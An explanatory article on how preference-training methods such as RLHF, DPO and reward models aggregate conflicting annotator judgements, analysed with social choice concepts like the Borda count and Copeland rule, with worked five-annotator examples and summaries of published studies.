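# Reward models, RLHF, DPO and related training methods: how they combine people's preferences, and why a high reward score is not consent

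## The five training methods and the choice they share

In preference training, developers use judgements about responses, often that one is better than another, to change how a language model behaves. It follows pre-training, the much larger stage in which the model learns from text, and accounts for much of the difference between a program that continues a document and an assistant that answers questions. The five main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimisation (DPO), rejection sampling and distillation.

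The methods work quite differently, but each uses judgements from many people, or from models standing in for people, to produce a single model. When the judgements conflict, the procedure has to determine which ones the model will follow. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, calls the part of the procedure that does this an *aggregation rule*. A developer who uses any of these methods has picked an aggregation rule, even without ever thinking about voting. Whether the people affected consented to the result is a separate question that comes later.

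### Why preference training comes second

A pre-trained model, or base model, has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. Given the beginning of a document, it produces a plausible continuation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has gone through the later stages of training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

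A model takes in text, called the *prompt*, and produces text, called the *response*. The prompt may be a single question or a whole conversation. The model gives every possible response a probability and draws one, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Viewed as a rule for assigning these probabilities, the model is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Preference training moves probability from some responses to others.

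Pre-training alone is not enough. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Preference training alone would not be enough either. Each comparison yields a single yes or no, which is far too little information to teach a model grammar or geography. Annotators can also choose only among responses that some model can already write, and if those responses are all gibberish, they have no basis for choosing.

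The second stage can still add a lot to a fixed base model. Lambert cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its second version kept most of the pre-training the same but changed the later training, and its average score on a set of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. In Lambert's view, later training mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has. That view probably fits light training recipes better than those of the frontier laboratories, which now spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

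### What each method does

In **supervised fine-tuning**, developers collect demonstrations, which are example responses that someone wrote or chose, and train the model to make them more probable, one token at a time. Pre-training uses the same arithmetic on different text.

**RLHF** starts with an annotator, a person whom the developer pays or asks to judge responses, comparing two responses to the same prompt and recording which is better. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each response a numerical score that predicts these choices, usually through a statistical formula called the Bradley–Terry model. The policy then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

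**DPO** trains the policy directly on the same kind of comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one.

**Rejection sampling** means generating several responses to each prompt, scoring them and fine-tuning on only the best. Lambert describes it as the most basic technique that uses a reward model.

**Distillation** copies one model, the teacher, into another, the student. The student may learn from the teacher's finished responses or, in more detail, from the probabilities the teacher gives each token.

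RLHF and DPO both need something to stop the policy from wandering off in pursuit of the preferences. They measure its movement from a *reference policy*, which is the model as it stood before preference training, typically after supervised fine-tuning. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, which says how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a given prompt, with π for the new policy and π_ref for the reference policy, it is

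KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ],

where the sum runs over all responses y. If the two policies agree everywhere, the result is zero. Suppose there are three possible responses and the reference policy gives each of them one third. Moving to one half, one quarter and one quarter costs about 0.06. Putting everything on a single response costs about 1.10. Putting everything on a response that the reference policy gave only one time in a hundred would cost 4.6, so the measure is hardest on behaviour that was rare before. A weight, β, sets how much the penalty counts: a smaller β lets the model move further.

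| Method | Input data | Who supplies it | Objective in words | What it assumes about disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with demonstrations | Paid writers; now very often a larger model | Make each demonstration more probable | Every demonstration is a good answer, including those that contradict each other |
| RLHF | Comparisons, then fresh prompts without labels | Annotators or an AI judge | Raise the average reward score, less a penalty for leaving the reference policy | One score per response holds for everybody; dissenting votes are noise around it |
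| DPO | Comparisons | Annotators, an AI judge, or a rule of thumb about which model writes better | Make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference policy | The same as RLHF, though no reward model appears |
| Rejection sampling | Prompts, several responses to each, and a scorer | A model writes the responses; a reward model, AI judge or automatic check scores them | Imitate the top-scoring responses | Whatever the scorer assumes; responses below the top leave no trace |
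| Distillation | A teacher's responses or token probabilities | The teacher model | Make the student's probabilities match the teacher's | The teacher's training has already settled it |

The last column shows the least visible part of each method. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research on this question, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe that standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one underlying truth. For some prompts that is a fair description. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, shows two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One names the scattering of short wavelengths, and the other trails off into "it's basically just physics". An annotator who picks the second has probably misclicked. But people also disagree about how blunt or cautious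 an answer should be. A minority vote on those questions is not a mistake, but the record of the comparison looks the same as it does for a misclick.

### How developers chain the methods

Real systems usually combine several methods. InstructGPT, from 2022, set the pattern for many later projects. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test. They wrote demonstrations for a dataset of about 13,000 training prompts, which OpenAI used to fine-tune its GPT-3 model. They then ranked model responses to prompts in a second dataset of about 33,000, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, OpenAI used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to train the fine-tuned model on 31,000 more prompts, without human labels, to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

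InstructGPT did well on the measure its makers chose, which was how often labellers preferred its responses. They preferred the largest model's responses to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and labellers who had produced no training data did so at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences the model was trained to follow were mostly those of their labellers and researchers, rather than any broader set of "human values". They left open how such models do on prompts where people disagree about the right behaviour.

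A current recipe has more stages and involves far fewer people. Apertus 1.5 is a pair of open models from a Swiss project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Apertus 1.5* how the team trained the smaller model, which has eight billion parameters. The team began with supervised fine-tuning on a mixture that included 3.7 million text examples. Larger models wrote many of the answers, so this stage was a form of distillation. For part of the data, the team sampled answers from several models and filtered them with automatic checks and an AI judge, which amounts to rejection sampling. The team then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can check the result, so this stage used no preferences.

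In the next stage, DPO, the model wrote 12 responses to each of roughly 243,000 prompts. Another model (Qwen3.6-27B) scored them for helpfulness, and the best and worst became the "preferred" and "rejected" pair. The prompts came from an existing preference dataset, but the team discarded its preference labels. The last stage was a short round of self-distillation on 8,354 prompts. A judge model read each response alongside the Apertus charter, a published statement of principles, and wrote advice on how to follow the charter more closely. The teacher and student were the same model, but only the teacher had the advice in its prompt. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities.

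No person compared two responses in the preference stage of Apertus 1.5. People's judgements still influenced it through the charter, the scoring instructions and the judge model's own training, but this influence was indirect and is hard to trace. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the makers of the open model Olmo 3 built 125,000 of its preference pairs without having a person or a model judge each pair. They counted the answer from a model with 32 billion parameters as preferred to the answer from a model with 0.6 billion.

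The order of the stages varies too. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher" that learned mainly through RLHF. NVIDIA then distilled it, along with specialists in reasoning, software tasks and vision, into one student, so the annotators' preferences reached the Super model indirectly, through the teacher. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that Meta kept a larger model's outputs only if their reward passed a threshold, distilled from that model, and also applied RLHF. When stages are combined like this, an early one may remove disagreement among people, and later stages can't recover it.

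### Five annotators and three responses

A small example makes the differences between the methods easier to see. Someone asks a model whether to accept a job offer. Response A sets out the considerations on each side with some care. Response B gives a blunt recommendation. Response C is response A again with a good deal of padding. Five annotators rank the three:

- two annotators like the careful approach and rank A first, C second, B third;
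- three annotators want a straight answer and rank B first, A second, C third.

The rankings, but not the job offer, come from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), which uses colours instead of responses. The two groups rank differently because they want different things, not because anyone is confused or careless.

One natural way to find the group's choice is *majority comparison*, which means counting how many people prefer each of two options, ignoring any other options.

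| Pair | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 3 to 2 | B |
| B against C | 3 to 2 | B |
| A against C | 5 to 0 | A |

B beats both of its rivals, so it is a *Condorcet winner*, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. A Condorcet winner does not always exist, because majority preferences can form a cycle in which a first option beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

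The *Borda count* ranks each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others, so the size of each victory matters. With the same votes, A gets 2 against B and 5 against C, for a total of 7. B gets 3 against A and 3 against C, for a total of 6. C gets 0 against A and 2 against B, for a total of 2. Each option could have won at most 10 votes, so the averages are 70%, 60% and 20%, and A comes first.

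A leads only because C is on the list. Without C, the Borda count would give B three votes and A two, and the rules would produce the same winner. With C included, everyone's preference for A over C, its padded twin, counts in A's favour, although it has no bearing on whether A is better than B.

Both rules are defensible, and neither is clearly right. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options, and here nobody ranks A last, whereas two of the five people rank B last. The usual complaint is that the Borda count rewards blandness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues hold that when a majority prefers one option, the model should return that option. A developer who trains on these five people's preferences will end up closer to one position than the other, whether or not they considered the choice.

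The following sections apply each method to the preferences of these five annotators. For methods that learn from comparisons, each person judges each of the three pairs once, giving 15 records. For methods that learn from demonstrations, each person contributes their favourite, giving two copies of A and three of B. The reference policy starts by giving A, B and C a probability of one third each.

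## What annotators are asked and what their answers measure

Real projects rarely collect judgements as completely as the five-annotator example does. A developer picks the annotators, tells them what to look for, decides which responses they see and discards some of their answers. Each of these decisions, made before training begins, can change what the model learns.

Two projects from 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT and an early Anthropic assistant, published enough detail to compare. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the Anthropic assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Practice may have changed since then.

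### From a person's judgement to a training record

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. To screen candidates, the researchers labelled a set of examples themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, with a soft cut-off at 75%. They also graded candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge. Of the 19 hired contractors who later answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

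Anthropic recruited mainly from US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. About 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the early data, and the researchers kept those whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not filter workers by agreement.

Screening annotators by their agreement with a researcher can exclude people with different tastes. Suppose the researcher screening the five annotators ranks A first, C second and B third. The two annotators who like the careful approach agree with the researcher on all three pairs. The three who want a straight answer agree only that A is better than C. If the test used this prompt alone and required 75% agreement, it would exclude those three, and the remaining two would agree with each other on every pair. A real screening test covers many prompts,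 so the effect would be weaker, but the test would still favour people who share the researchers' tastes, as well as people who read carefully.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for their labellers and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. While collecting training data, they told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so a labeller who followed the instructions could give opposite verdicts on the same pair of responses. Writing the instructions was one way the researchers were "aligning to our preferences", as they put it. They also pointed out that OpenAI's customers had supplied most of the prompts, and that the labellers were answering as part of a paid job.

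Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers less guidance than OpenAI did. They did not want to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let workers interpret the words "as they see fit". But Anthropic did give them worked examples, including one in which a person with a cat asks how to introduce a new dog. It praised an answer that gave correct advice with modest caveats, and condemned one that cited invented statistics. It also told workers that the assistant should be polite and friendly, and staff discussed difficult cases with the regular workers on Slack.

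The two projects also put annotators in different positions. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and ranking nine produces 36 pairwise comparisons. Customers had written most of the prompts, so the labellers had to guess what the customer wanted, and they could not see where the response would be used. Anthropic's workers wrote their own messages, so they knew what they had asked for. At each turn they chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from there. For a separate harmlessness dataset, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful response.

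Finally, the developer decides which answers to keep. OpenAI encouraged labellers to mark similar responses as tied, then dropped the ties before training its reward model. Anthropic recorded how strongly each worker preferred a response, discarded the weakest grade and weighted the rest equally. Some developers also remove contested items. The original release of NVIDIA's preference dataset HelpSteer2, for example, left out samples with high disagreement, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverging Preferences*. Applied to the five annotators, a rule like that could remove both pairs that include B and keep only A against C, where everyone agrees. The model would then learn to avoid padding but would learn nothing about whether to be careful or blunt, which is the question that divides the five.

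### What agreement rates can and cannot show

Developers often check labels by measuring agreement: how often two people who judge the same pair choose the same response. Guessing gives 50%.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI report that the labellers who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, a rate they called poor. OpenAI compared labellers with each other, Anthropic compared crowdworkers with researchers, and the two companies used different conversations, so the higher figures do not show that OpenAI's labels were better.

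Agreement depends heavily on how hard the comparison is. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and about 80% on the easiest. Agreement was about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion presumably corrected some oversights, but it may also have led them to adopt a shared convention.

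Anthropic had the same problem when it asked crowdworkers to review each other's conversations. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between two sophisticated responses is harder. Paying for agreement would have encouraged dull conversations, so the researchers relied on spot checks of the workers' writing instead.

In the five-annotator example, agreement is limited even though nobody has made a mistake. All five annotators agree on A against C, but the other two comparisons each split three to two. On each of those, two annotators picked at random agree only 40% of the time, because four of the ten possible pairs of people are on the same side (three in the majority and one in the minority). Average agreement across the three comparisons is 60%.

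Now imagine five annotators who all hold the same opinion but click on the wrong response with probability e. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

(1 − e)² + e².

The agreement rate is also 60% when the error rate e is about 28%. An error rate of about 16% would give 73% agreement, which is close to InstructGPT's figure. A developer therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the annotators share one view but make careless mistakes, or answer carefully but are split between two views.

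Whether low agreement among annotators is a problem depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that checking agreement makes sense when annotators are supposed to track a standard, such as the designers' wishes or a matter of fact, but not when they are supposed to represent a population with varied views.

High agreement also has limits. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns against testing a model with the same pool of labellers who trained it. A model can do well on such a test by satisfying those labellers, even if their judgements don't capture what matters.

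### Four causes of disagreement

Annotators can disagree about a pair of responses for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | What might reduce the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An annotator misses a false step in a mathematical answer | More time, or a second opinion |
| Ambiguous task | A user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server; one response describes the server, the other acts like one | Asking the user what they meant |
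| Different readings of a word | "Helpful" means informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another | Defining the word |
| Different values or tastes | One annotator wants the model to list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet; another wants it to say that there are none | Possibly nothing that better labelling can provide |

The server and pet examples come from Zhang and colleagues, and the "helpful" example comes from *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026). The categories overlap in practice. A developer who defines "helpful" as "informative" will get more agreement, but partly by replacing some annotators' standard with its own.

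Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which causes are common. They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets that had been released with only combined judgements. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The team counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding cases where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it *significantly* better.

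The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes, sometimes several to one pair.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the response should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In MultiPref, another 20% of the disagreements involved two refusals that differed in manner. Most disagreement was about style or what the user had meant, and less of it came from errors. The percentages are rough because they come from small samples and the researchers inferred the causes from the text instead of asking the annotators. When three of the researchers labelled the same cases independently, they agreed only moderately.

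Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement between people. A model could reflect it by giving two contested responses similar scores. They trained several reward models on these datasets and found that the gaps between scores were about as large for pairs on which people disagreed as for pairs on which people agreed. This held even when the researchers trained on every individual judgement instead of the majority vote.

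They also measured how well a small gap between two reward scores identifies a contested pair. Their statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, and guessing would score 0.5. Standard Bradley–Terry reward models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, so a wide gap between their reward scores is not evidence that people agree.

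An AI judge did no better at recognizing disagreement among annotators. On MultiPref, it declared a winner in about 74% of pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73% of pairs with high agreement. When annotators had split over whether the model should comply with or refuse a request, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

Disagreement about values is harder to isolate. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts, so the results do not show how common disagreement is in general. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal participants tended to give lower ones. These differences were systematic but small. Demographic and psychological traits explained about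 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when interactions between traits were included, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Much of the remaining variation could reflect values that the questionnaires missed, or it could mean that some participants had no settled view.

### Whether there was a preference to record

Ghafouri and colleagues take up that second possibility. They argue that developers should ask whether an answer expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others.

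Two findings from research on surveys and decisions bear on what annotators' answers measure. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers that were barely related. Researchers call such an answer a *non-attitude*, meaning that the person has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A *constructed preference* is one a person assembles on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For instance, people react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same fact.

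Ghafouri and colleagues expect most people to have a stable preference when one response is clearly better. But they worry about unfamiliar or value-laden judgements, which matter most for decisions about how a model should behave.

Their basic test is consistency. If someone has a genuine preference, it should survive being asked twice or in different words. (The test cannot catch different readings of a criterion, since a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent.)

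#### Asking the same person twice

The first test used PRISM, a 2024 dataset for which Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants talked with language models and scored the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases of the same person scoring two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

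They then examined 44 of these cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and four as signs of confusion or inattention. They judged the remaining case to be a real attitude that had not yet settled. Since they had selected only inconsistent cases, these proportions don't describe annotation as a whole. The classification also depends on their view of what anyone could care about. They assumed nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, but a person's score for one might reasonably depend on what they had just been reading.

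#### Asking in different words

The second test used the PluriHarms ratings. The researchers picked three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. Across these pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and a reworded version at 0. In four other pairs, one prompt was plainly worse by the researchers' criteria, but annotators rated it as less harmful by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases.

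The paired prompts may not be equivalent. In one pair, about finding weaknesses in software, only the first version includes the words "without exploiting them" and only the second includes a request for "detailed steps". The paper acknowledges that a single researcher made the judgments about equivalence.

#### Removing the inconsistent annotators

For each PluriHarms annotator, the researchers measured how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random sets of prompts rated by the same person. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. To see how this would affect the labels a developer ends up with, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority verdict on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped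 the verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

That figure is probably too high, though the effect is still substantial at 11.3%. According to the paper's appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts flipped when the team drew only from the more consistent half, and another 11 flipped when it drew only from the *less* consistent half. The headline figure appears to add the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

The measure of inconsistency may also be unreliable. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from harmless to dangerous. An annotator who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones will give more varied ratings within a theme than one who rates everything on that theme as very harmful. Some of the "inconsistent" annotators may therefore have been drawing finer distinctions, which would also help explain why the "consistent" ones were harsher. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering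 annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

#### Can unstable answers still be useful?

An unstable choice can still carry information. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can reasonably learn from it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but argue that it does not apply to answers that reflect no preference or that depend on something irrelevant, such as wording or the order of the responses.

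Of these two exceptions, random answers do less damage than an irrelevant influence that pushes everyone the same way. Suppose 60% of people prefer B to A, but half of all the recorded answers are coin flips. The recorded share for B falls to 55%. Any single label is less reliable, but B still wins with enough answers. A shared irrelevant influence can reverse the result, and collecting more answers will not correct it.

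Both patterns appear in the PluriHarms pairs. For the two software prompts, 22% of participants changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average moved by only about one point because the changes cancelled out. For the two reactor prompts, the average dropped by 15 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that these inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which counts against the simpler explanation of inattention. Personal characteristics also did little to predict who would be inconsistent. They suggest that developers show annotators 5 to 8% of their items a second time, which would add about $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. Most preference datasets do not include such repeats. To save money, InstructGPT's researchers had only one contractor label most comparisons, so nobody can tell from a label whether a second person, or the same person a week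 later, would have chosen differently.

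## Reward models: turning many comparisons into one score

The comparisons that a reward model learns from usually leave out who made each choice. When annotators disagree, the data show only that the same kind of response sometimes wins and sometimes loses, but the model is still trained to give each response a single score.

### How developers build and train a reward model

Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, because it already handles text well. The language model converts text into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and its last layer turns the embedding into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace that layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results to produce the reward score. Training adjusts these weights and, in many projects, the rest of the model as well.

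Annotators make choices and do not give scores, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y beats y′) = σ( r(y) − r(y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r(y) is the score of response y, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than another wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95% of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess use the same formula. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them, and a score of 4 means nothing without another score to compare it to.

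For each comparison, the *logistic loss* measures how badly the scores predicted the annotator's choice:

loss = log( 1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))) ).

The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 2.30 when it is 10%. Training adjusts the scores to make the total loss as small as possible.

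In each training step, the program takes a batch of comparisons, computes the scores of both responses in each one, and adjusts the model's weights to raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's. The strength of this push equals the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. If the model gave the person's actual choice a 90% probability, the push is 0.1, and if it gave that choice 10%, the push is 0.9. A misclick and a sincere minority opinion produce equally strong pushes when the model gave them the same probability.

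Suppose the scores of A, B and C in the five-annotator example all start at zero, and the first step uses all 15 comparisons. Each comparison pushes the winner up by 0.5 and the loser down by 0.5. A won seven of its ten comparisons, so its net push is +2. B won six, for a net push of +1, and C won two, for −3. After this step A is ahead of B, although three of the five annotators prefer B to A.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

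More training does not return B to first place. As A's score rises, the model predicts more wins for A, so each recorded win raises A's score by less. The scores stop changing when the model predicts as many wins for each response as the annotators recorded. With C's score set to 0, the final scores are about 1.55 for A and 1.24 for B.

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
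| A over B | 40% | 58% |
| A over C | 100% | 82% |
| B over C | 60% | 78% |

A's two recorded percentages add up to 140, and so do its two predicted percentages. B's add up to 120 in both cases. But the individual predictions are wrong, and one reverses the majority preference. The model predicts that A beats B 58% of the time, although 60% of annotators prefer B.

No set of three scores could have reproduced these votes. If B beats A more than half the time, B must have the higher score, so it must also beat C more often than A does. But A beats C every time, and B beats C only 60% of the time. Including C causes the mismatch. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) note in *Differential Voting* that for a single pair, the logistic loss always favours the majority's choice. If the developer trained on A against B alone, B would lead by 0.41 and the model would correctly predict that B wins 60% of the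 time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count if there are unlimited comparisons, the developer draws pairs evenly, and the model can give each response any score.

The proof has two steps:

1. At the best fit, nudging any one score up or down cannot reduce the loss. This requires each response's predicted average win rate to equal its recorded average win rate, which is its Borda count.
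2. A response with score t has a predicted average win rate equal to the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z on the list, counting a response against itself as half a win. This average rises with t, and the formula is the same for every response. So the response with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

If one response wins all its comparisons, there is no best fit, because raising that response's score always lowers the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the squares of the scores, which keeps them finite and preserves the Borda order.

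The mathematics is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the first step to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did others later, and Anderson and colleagues published something close to the full theorem in 2009. Most early authors assumed each contestant had a single underlying strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues asked what the fit does when that assumption fails because annotators want different things.

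The condition about drawing pairs evenly matters in practice. If the developer compared C with A and B only half as often as A with B, A and B would tie, and if C appeared any less often, B would lead. The choice between careful and blunt answers would then depend on how often annotators saw a padded one. (DPO is sensitive to sampling too, as the section on that method explains.)

The other conditions never hold exactly. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list the ways preference modelling differs from an election. Voters usually rank a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas annotators see a few samples from an endless supply of possible responses, and the reward model must then score responses nobody has judged. Developers also often generate a new pair of responses for each comparison, so the model can detect a 60–40 split only by treating similar pairs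 as repeats. The theorem is best read as a description of the goal of training, but in a small simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores did stay close to the Borda count.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose two of the three people who like B falsely report that they prefer C to A. A's total drops from seven wins to five, C's rises to four, and B comes first with six. Dai and Fleisig consider this less of a concern for reward models than for elections, because there are so many possible responses. To lie effectively, an annotator would also need some idea of what everyone else was judging.

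### When the annotators had different instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that influences a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. Anthropic's 2022 data contain both kinds. When a reward model is trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together, its input does not show which standard applied to each comparison.

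The researchers trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They tested all three on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak, they checked whether a safe response or a harmful one got the higher score. They also measured how often each reward model's scores matched annotators' judgments about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

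| Training data and method | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distributional and cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model scored between the other two on both measures. It rated a quarter of these harmful answers above the safe ones. That rate resulted from combining two sets of judgements made for different purposes, not from anyone's decision.

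The last row shows the researchers' proposed fix, *distributional preference learning*. The model gives each response a range of possible scores, and a wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting people's choices. The cautious version judges each response by the bottom of its range. This caution made the difference, because without it the same model scored the harmful response higher 32.1% of the time, worse than the standard method.

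Marking down contested responses makes sense when the contested response helps someone do harm. It is harder to justify for the five annotators, where it would probably favour A, which nobody ranks last, over B, which two people rank last. The method also treats the scores of two responses as varying independently, so it can represent that opinions of B are divided, but not that the people who like B best are the ones who rank A second.

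### What majority labels change

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. For the five annotators, the training data would record that B beats A, B beats C and A beats C. B wins both of its contests, A wins one and C wins none, so the reward model ranks them B, A, C.

This is the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. The loss function and the annotators' opinions are unchanged, but the reward model favours careful answers if the developer keeps every vote and blunt ones if the developer first reduces the votes on each pair to the majority choice.

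Even a majority vote among only some of the annotators is enough to put B first. If there are many prompts like this one, and three of the five annotators are drawn at random for each pair, the majority of the three prefers B to A 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. B's average win rate is then 70%, compared with 65% for A.

With majority labels, a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote become the same record, and the size of the score gaps has no basis in the votes. An and colleagues show that when all the labels for a pair agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the gap grows until a penalty on large scores or an early end to training stops it. With an equal penalty on all three scores, the gap between B and A equals the gap between A and C, even though the first reflects a disagreement over how people want advice and the second a unanimous dislike of padding.

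The Copeland rule also can't pick a winner when majority preferences among three options form a cycle, because each option then wins one contest. The rule needs several votes per pair, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one.

### Near-duplicate responses

A Borda count depends on which other options are on the list, so adding copies of an option can change the result. Suppose the developer samples more responses to the job offer question and gets several slightly reworded versions of B. All five annotators regard these versions as equally good and choose between them at random.

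| Versions of B on the list | A's average win rate | Average for each version of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 57% |
| 3 | 55% | 55% |
| 4 | 52% | 54% |

With four versions of B, the blunt answer overtakes the careful one, even though nobody has changed their mind. Extra copies of C would instead widen A's lead.

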